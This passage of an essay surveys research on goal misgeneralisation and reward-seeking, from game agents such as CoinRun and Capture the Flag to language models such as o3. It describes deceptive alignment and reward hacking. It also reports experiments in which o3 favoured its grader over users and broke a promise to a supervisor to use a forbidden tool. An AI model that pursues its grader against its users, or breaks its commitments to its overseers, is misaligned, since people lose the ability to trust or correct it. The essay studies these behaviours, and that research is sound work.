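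Looking inside the network doesn't settle what the agent pursues either. The researchers found a neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag, and the value estimate was sensitive to the sight of flags and other players. An agent would need this information whichever of the three things it pursued.

Even an agent that faithfully pursued its internal reward would not be playing purely to win. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. The FTW table mixes the two by design, since picking up a flag is useful only if it helps the team win.

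### A learned objective and two training loops

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a trained system could end up with its own objective. Training searches for network parameters that do well on some measure, which the paper calls the base objective. This search may find a network that also searches, by scoring possible plans against an objective represented inside the network and choosing the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

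Training affects the mesa-objective only through the behaviour it produces, so a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective can survive if the same actions serve both during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this mismatch a failure of inner alignment, as distinct from a failure of outer alignment, in which the base objective isn't what the designers wanted. They also describe a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a system that understands it is being trained behaves well only so that training won't change its objective.

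Capture the Flag has two training processes, whereas their account has only one. A mismatch can therefore arise between what the designers want and winning, between winning and the reward table, or between the reward table and whatever the network pursues.

The evolved table is part of the training process, and the network can't read it. Any objective the network has would be somewhere in its own parameters, so the table is not the mesa-objective, even though both are "internal" in some sense.

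Selection by match results puts some pressure on the network's objective as well as on the table, but this pressure is fairly weak because a network goes through well over a thousand updates based on internal reward for every round of copying. More importantly, both loops learn from the same matches. The outer loop adds a second objective but no new situations, so it can't remove a tendency that only matters in situations that never come up in those matches.

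The FTW agent may not be a mesa-optimiser, since it could play well with a large collection of habits and no internal search. Deceptive alignment seems very unlikely in its case, because pixels and rewards from one video game give a network little chance to learn that it is being trained. A habit that still works outside training, but towards the wrong goal, is enough for goal misgeneralisation, even without search or deception.

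### Is reward what an agent pursues?

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that a reinforcement learning agent need not pursue reward, although many people assume it must, more or less by definition. In his account, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation needn't refer to reward.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of such computations that uses Turner's example of a robot rewarded for picking up rubbish. The robot might learn something like "if the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view, run the grabbing routine". Reward strengthens this pattern, but the pattern responds to rubbish.

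Turner also uses the example of drugs to argue that learners don't always come to pursue whatever gives the most reward. If they did, the existence of a sufficiently rewarding drug would be enough to make anyone an addict. But someone who has never taken the drug has never had that reward, so nothing has reinforced taking it. They can also foresee what it would do to them and stay away.

Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest return, but only if they update every state. Value iteration, for example, keeps a value estimate for every state and updates each one from its neighbours, so a large reward far away gradually raises the value of every state that leads to it. An agent that learns only from its own experience, however, may never visit the state with the large reward, particularly if its existing habits lead elsewhere.

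Critics replied that this understates how much training would tend to favour pursuing reward. Gradient descent selects policies that get a lot of reward. A system that understands its situation well should get at least as much by choosing actions for their predicted reward as by trying to complete the task, and more wherever the reward is slightly wrong. Others accepted that pursuing reward isn't inevitable but thought Turner had not shown that it was unlikely. Some who sided with Turner argued that reward is an unnatural goal for a network because it has no obvious meaning outside training.

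The answer depends largely on whether the agent can predict the reward itself, and whether training includes situations where acting on that prediction earns more reward than pursuing the task. A weak agent probably meets neither condition, so Turner seems right about most game-playing networks. The critics' argument gets stronger as agents become more capable.

His claim also doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning agent. The planning agents that Sorg and colleagues studied are built to choose the plan with the most internal reward, so they pursue that reward. An FTW agent has no such built-in planner.

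However, the network receives its previous internal reward as an input at every step, so that reward can still affect its behavior after training stops. The network could in principle have learned to notice which events produce reward and to play accordingly.

That ability would have been little use in training, though, because the tables changed rarely and in small steps, and a good event never became a bad one. The number was more useful as a sign that something had just happened. Having reward as an input doesn't make reward the agent's goal, just as a driver can use a speedometer without trying to get the highest possible reading.

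### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the player must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

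The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned equal reward in training. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this failure much less common.

Another of their games had locked chests, which gave reward when opened, and keys, which gave none. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had come to pursue keys as an end in themselves, even though they earned no reward. Removing the pick-up reward from the FTW table therefore wouldn't guarantee an agent that treats flags only as a means of winning.

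In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It mostly chose the gem, so it appeared to favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the experiment and tested them on over 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). These agents detected the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change which channel they used, so "prefers yellow" was people's description of something more arbitrary.

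In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly steer the agent by changing them. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the experiment most directly relevant to the FTW agent's reward input. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert that knew the order. After training, they replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent had learned to follow its partner, so it followed the new player and collected penalties, although it could observe its own reward.

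This is an actual case of an agent that sees its reward falling and carries on regardless, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such agents pursue reward. It doesn't prove that an FTW agent would do the same.

### The comparison with biological evolution

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want food, play and company, and who often use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues use this as an example of an optimiser producing another optimiser with different objectives. Human desires served reproduction reasonably well in the environment where they evolved, but technology later helped people satisfy those desires without reproducing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) warn that they expect something similar from powerful AI systems, whose preferences may match their training targets only until the systems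 have better options.

Quintin Pope rejected the inference in essays published in 2023. He argues that evolution shapes a person's behaviour only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up a learning process and some built-in rewards. The person then learns from their own experience. AI developers, by contrast, usually adjust the network itself, many times, based on behaviour they can observe. Pope therefore thinks learning within one person's lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is.

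He also questions whether modern tastes are an example of misgeneralisation. People who love ice cream learned to want it by eating it and finding it rewarding, rather than by carrying over a taste learned on the savannah. On this view, the main lesson is that one shouldn't reward a learner for things one doesn't want.

Pope's objection is a good one against drawing conclusions about ordinary AI training, which has no separate process that evolves rewards. The Capture the Flag training has such a process, so the comparison with evolution fits it much better. The comparison still isn't exact, because FTW agents also inherit trained networks, which means selection acts directly on learned behaviour.

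The dispute also helps separate two experiments that are easy to confuse. One is to take a trained FTW network, change the game and see what the network does, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. The other is to keep the evolved table but train a new network in the changed game, which is closer to what happened with ice cream. Metoyer's shortcut experiment was the second kind, and a designer could fix the problem it exposed by changing the reward. In the coin experiment, the reward was already right, and the remedy was more varied training.

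The comparison gives some reason to expect that agents trained on evolved rewards will pursue things other than the outer objective. I don't think it's much help in predicting how far they will stray from that objective, because that depends on how varied the training is and what happens after it.

### Does training make language models seek reward?

Game-playing networks may be too simple to pursue reward as such, but a language model has learned from its training text how models are trained and graded, and it can reason about both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model behave according to what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

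A summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example of reward-seeking. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may suspect a test or act on beliefs it never writes down. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader likes one style of code and users like the opposite, and a second copy on the same documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies use a style shows whether the grader's or the users' preference affects the model more.

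It is important that the two sides disagree. If the documents covered only the grader, the model might infer that users probably want the same thing and write that way to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the run, against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

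They also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

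The late version was already breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents. So most of its change came from learning that the grader favoured honesty, and it became much more honest, but apparently for the wrong reason.

As a check, the researchers used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model it came from. The other shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

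The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method took a lot of adjustment to work. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't overturn the original result, since the models differ, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking without always doing so. Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 study, makes a stronger claim in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, writing that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

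### Why a trait can spread without being rewarded

The coin experiment and the o3 experiment both involve something becoming common in training although nobody set out to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Leaving out changes that happen during copying, it is

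change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

where z measures the trait, w is fitness, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and 60 per cent of those earn a reward of 1, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If the next batch copies the answers in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises by the covariance between trait and reward (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05) divided by the average reward (0.5). The share therefore rises by 0.1, to 60 per cent, even if the reward doesn't measure the trait.

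In the paper's simplest test, a small policy learned from a reward that depended only on the quality of each action. Traits correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread. Turner makes the same point about the drug that nobody has tried.

Reward-seeking could spread in this way if models that think about the grader tend to score better. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training gets more diverse. As a cruder example, suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01, reward-seeking starts with 0.000001, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever worked. After 20 rounds in that one environment, the habit is still 10,000 times as strong, because both weights double each time. If the 20 rounds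 take place in 20 different environments, each with its own habit, every habit doubles once, to 0.02. Reward-seeking works in all of them, so it doubles 20 times and reaches about 1.05.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

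This is awkward because varied training was also the remedy for the agent that ran past the coin. Variety breaks the link between the coin and the end of a level, but doing the task still goes together with getting a high score from the grader. The two separate only when the grader makes mistakes, and then an agent that pursues reward scores higher than one that pursues the task.

A capable model could pursue something other than reward with the same result. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do as well as possible under selection, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

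### From language models back to game agents

Selection applies to game agents as much as to language models. A reward weight can spread because it happened to belong to an FTW network that played well, and a habit of running right can spread because the coin was on the right.

The o3 findings apply much less well to an FTW agent. They depend on a model that can form beliefs about a grader from documents, and an FTW agent can't read. Meinke makes a related distinction between reward hacking, where an agent gets high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and reward-seeking, where it works out what would be rewarded and acts on that. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward.

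The design of the o3 experiment could still be useful. One could keep an FTW agent's network fixed and change the reward number it receives, rather than what it believes. One copy would receive a large positive number after each tag and nothing after a pick-up, and another copy would receive the reverse. If the copies gradually began to favour different events over a match, they would be following their reward signal. If both kept fetching flags, reward would probably have had its effect during training, as Turner suggests.

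The second result seems more likely for the agents that DeepMind trained. An agent trained on hundreds of games, each with a new reward table, might differ. The number would be its best guide to what was rewarded in the current game, and following it would be the only habit that worked in every game.
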